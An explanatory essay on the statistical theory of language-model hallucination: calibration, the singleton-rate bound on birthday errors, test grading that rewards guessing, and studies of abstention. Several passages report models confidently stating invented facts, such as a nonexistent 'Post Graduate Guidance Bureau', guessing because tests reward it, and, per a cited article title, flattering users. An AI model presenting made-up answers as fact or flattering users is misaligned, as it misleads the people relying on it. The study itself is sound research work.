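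Kalai and colleagues argue that one can predict the rate of a language model's false statements from its training text, without examining the model. They build on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which derived such errors from facts the text leaves undetermined.

### Calibration

The domain is prompts that ask for facts. The range is the plausible responses to each prompt, which are either valid or errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The theory assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the model can't be copying its errors from that text.

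The normative part is an assumption that a model trained to predict text will be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. For Kalai and Vempala, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. Kalai and colleagues need only a weaker condition. Take the set A of all responses whose probability, according to the model, is above some threshold. The model's total probability for A should match the text's:

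$$\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)| \approx 0$$

Here p̂ is the model's probability, p is the probability in the text, and δ is the miscalibration. If the model assigned these responses a total probability of 50 per cent when they make up 60 per cent of the text, scaling up all their probabilities would lower its loss. Training should find this improvement because it is so simple.

Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A model that assigns every date the same probability of being a person's birthday can be calibrated. A perfect predictor of the text would also be calibrated and would never make an error, but it would need far more data than anyone has.

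### From judging answers to giving them

The proof turns the model into a judge of whether responses are valid. Half of the responses it judges come from real text, and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a response if the model's probability for it is above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. If V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, then:

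$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misjudgment rate} \;-\; \frac{V}{E} \;-\; \delta$$

The judge can go wrong in two ways, one of which is accepting an error. It does this when the model generates the error with a probability above 1/E. With a single prompt, each error makes up 1/(2E) of the judge's test, so an accepted error contributes at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

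The judge can also reject a valid response. Calibration requires the model's total probability for rejected responses to match their total probability in the text. The valid ones have a combined probability of at most V/E, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest of the total must belong to errors.

A calibrated model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false ones. The argument doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction, so it applies to any system fitted to the distribution of text.

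### Birthdays mentioned once

Kalai and colleagues call facts arbitrary if each answer is random and independent of the others. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's, so the judge can only guess about anyone whose birthday is missing from the training text.

Nobody can count the missing birthdays directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often they will come up. If we remove one mention of a birthday at random from the text, the chance that this birthday appears nowhere else equals the share of mentions that are the only mention of that person's birthday. A new question drawn from the same source is much like the removed mention, so it has about the same chance of being about a missing birthday.

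Suppose the text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, with 10 celebrities mentioned 80 times each and 200 other people mentioned once each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20 per cent, so about 20 per cent of new questions should concern people whose birthdays the text omits. If the text nearly always follows birthday questions with a date, a calibrated model will also give dates for these people, and it will be right about once in 365 times. A base model should therefore get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong.

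The 20 per cent is a share of mentions, not of people. In this example, 95 per cent of the people appear only once. The model could memorise these people's birthdays, so the predicted errors fall on people whose birthdays never appear.

The full bound for arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

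N is the number of training examples, and E is 364 for birthdays. The third term matters a good deal. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and perfect calibration, the guarantee is:

| Training examples | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | No guarantee |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum by memorising every birthday in the text and assigning equal probability to every possible date for the rest.

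The 2023 bound did not account for prompts or for answers of "I don't know". It also subtracted 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so it guaranteed nothing in the 20 per cent example. It does work for facts with far more false alternatives. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version with weaker assumptions guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough.

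Relaxing some of the assumptions would probably increase errors, because real text contains falsehoods, people can state one fact in many ways, and users ask questions unlike those in the training text. But relaxing the independence assumption could reduce errors, because real facts often follow patterns. Kalai and Vempala use the example of what people eat for lunch. A model could learn the habits of someone who eats the same lunch every day, and would then make fewer errors than the bound predicts.

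### Ambiguous questions and missing evidence

A question about someone's birthday is unambiguous because it has one true answer, but the model lacks evidence of what that answer is. Kalai and colleagues explicitly exclude ambiguous questions from their theory. If someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model describes mobile phones, the response can't count as an error under their definition, because the prompt doesn't specify which kind the person meant.

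The two problems call for different responses. The right reply to an ambiguous question may be to ask what the person meant, but a model that doesn't know someone's birthday needs to look it up or admit that it doesn't know. Some questions have both problems. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes from a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) describe asking Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for. An abbreviation can have several meanings, so asking for context would have been reasonable. But one of the model's suggestions was the "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which doesn't exist.

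If we strictly require errors to fall on ambiguous inputs, false birthdays count against the claim that a base model computes true answers, which seems correct, but not against the claim that it predicts text. When a page is about to give the birthday of someone the model has never come across, the best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 5.9. A model that put 99 per cent on "I don't know" and divided the rest among the dates would have a loss of 10.5.

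The prediction becomes a false statement only when a program picks one date and presents it as an answer. Kalai and Vempala make the same point with a sentence about a woman eating a tuna sandwich. "Sandwich" is a good suggestion after "tuna" on a phone keyboard, but most sentences of this kind would be false if a model made them up.

The error requirement should therefore also allow errors where the learner lacks evidence. But a theorist could then blame any model failure on missing evidence. The singleton rate avoids this problem because researchers can calculate it from the training text without seeing the model's answers.

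### Errors on facts the data do settle

Kalai and colleagues attribute other errors to models that are too weak to capture a pattern that exists. One example is the trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it can't use "She" to choose "her mind" over "his mind". If "he" and "she" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

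Counting letters is a more recent example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The related DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. This explanation is lower-level, like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku's errors with "@@", and doesn't involve missing evidence.

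Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but Kalai and Vempala concluded that nothing about the statistics makes them unavoidable. Authors and publishers mention most publications in several places, so few should appear only once in the training text. If Kalai and Vempala were right, better models should be able to stop inventing references without giving up calibration. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article by Губайловский in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. This fits the prediction, though later training to abstain could have the same effect.

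### Tests that reward guessing

Neither bound means that a finished product must hallucinate. A program that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text badly. Avoiding errors can also reduce the variety of a model's output. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study a trade-off in which a model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid statements or misses some valid ones.

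Gaps in the training text alone don't explain why models still guess after developers train them further to be more accurate and honest. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave little.

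They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 per cent, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 60 per cent sure then expects to score:

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

The model should abstain, whereas under ordinary grading it should guess. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the right function depends on the scoring rule.

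"Calibration" can mean that a model's probabilities match how often people write something, or that they match how often its answers are right. According to a summary of Vempala's talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), later training destroys calibration and encourages guessing. According to the theorem, a model can get below the minimum error rate only by being miscalibrated. These claims are compatible because they use different meanings of the word. A model that answers "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person is badly calibrated in the first sense, because people rarely write that, but may be perfectly calibrated in the second.

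Both papers cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. OpenAI measured this on multiple-choice questions, so the finding is only indirect evidence of the kind of calibration the theorem needs.

### Testing the link with singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory in controlled simulations. They varied how many facts appeared only once, and the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

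Changing the data and the calibration separately is a good test, and both results agreed with the theory. The relationship held well outside the range where the 2025 bound guarantees anything, since there were only about 5,000 examples. But researchers can make simulated facts as arbitrary as the theory requires. A harder test would be to count birthdays in the training text of an open base model and predict the model's error rate from the count.

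### Whether grading causes the guessing

The grading explanation has less direct support. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of the time 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This should especially catch errors caused by missing evidence, because two guesses at an unknown birthday rarely match.

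The check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28 per cent of questions to 9 per cent, but also reduced its right answers from 71 per cent to 61. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44 per cent to 14, and right answers from 49 per cent to 42. Someone who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for every model. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the check improved the scores of all four models, including when wrong answers carried no penalty and the check was used to choose the better of two guesses.

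This shows that ordinary grading penalises caution, but not that it made the models guess. Some versions of the questions offered 0.75 or 0.9 of a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as deducting 3 or 9 points for an error. All four models abstained more, yet without the check they still scored less than they would have by never answering, so their guessing was not just a sensible response to the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues can reply that developers choose data and methods that do well on ordinary tests, and that this makes models overconfident. Training two copies of one model, penalising errors in only one, would test this.

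Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give false answers. Live in the Future lists results from spring 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both have an accuracy of about 57 per cent, but their hallucination rates are 86 and 36 per cent. These rates must be shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, since 57 and 86 add up to more than 100, so GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all the questions and Claude to about 15 per cent. If the two models know about equally much, gaps in their knowledge can't explain this difference, which probably comes from their later training.

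By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Such results fit the account, which always allowed that models could abstain, but they support it only weakly. The theorem sets no minimum rate for models with further training, so a rate of 86 per cent would have fitted equally well.

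### Which gaps a model fills

A model that has learned to abstain may either guess or refuse when it lacks evidence. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four small models with questions about invented subjects, so every specific answer was a fabrication. Evidence was equally absent for every question, yet the kind of fact requested helped predict whether a model would make up an answer or refuse.

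One explanation that fits the theory is that people write "unknown" more often about some kinds of fact than others, and the models have learned this. Researchers could check by counting how often "unknown" appears with each kind of fact. Another explanation concerns the algorithm. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a circuit in one of its models that produces "I don't know" by default. A signal that a name is familiar switches the circuit off, sometimes even when the model has learned the name but not the answer.

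If such errors arise this way, a model should invent birthdays more often for people whom the text mentions many times without giving a birthday than for people it never mentions. The singleton rate can't predict that difference, because neither group's birthdays appear in the text.
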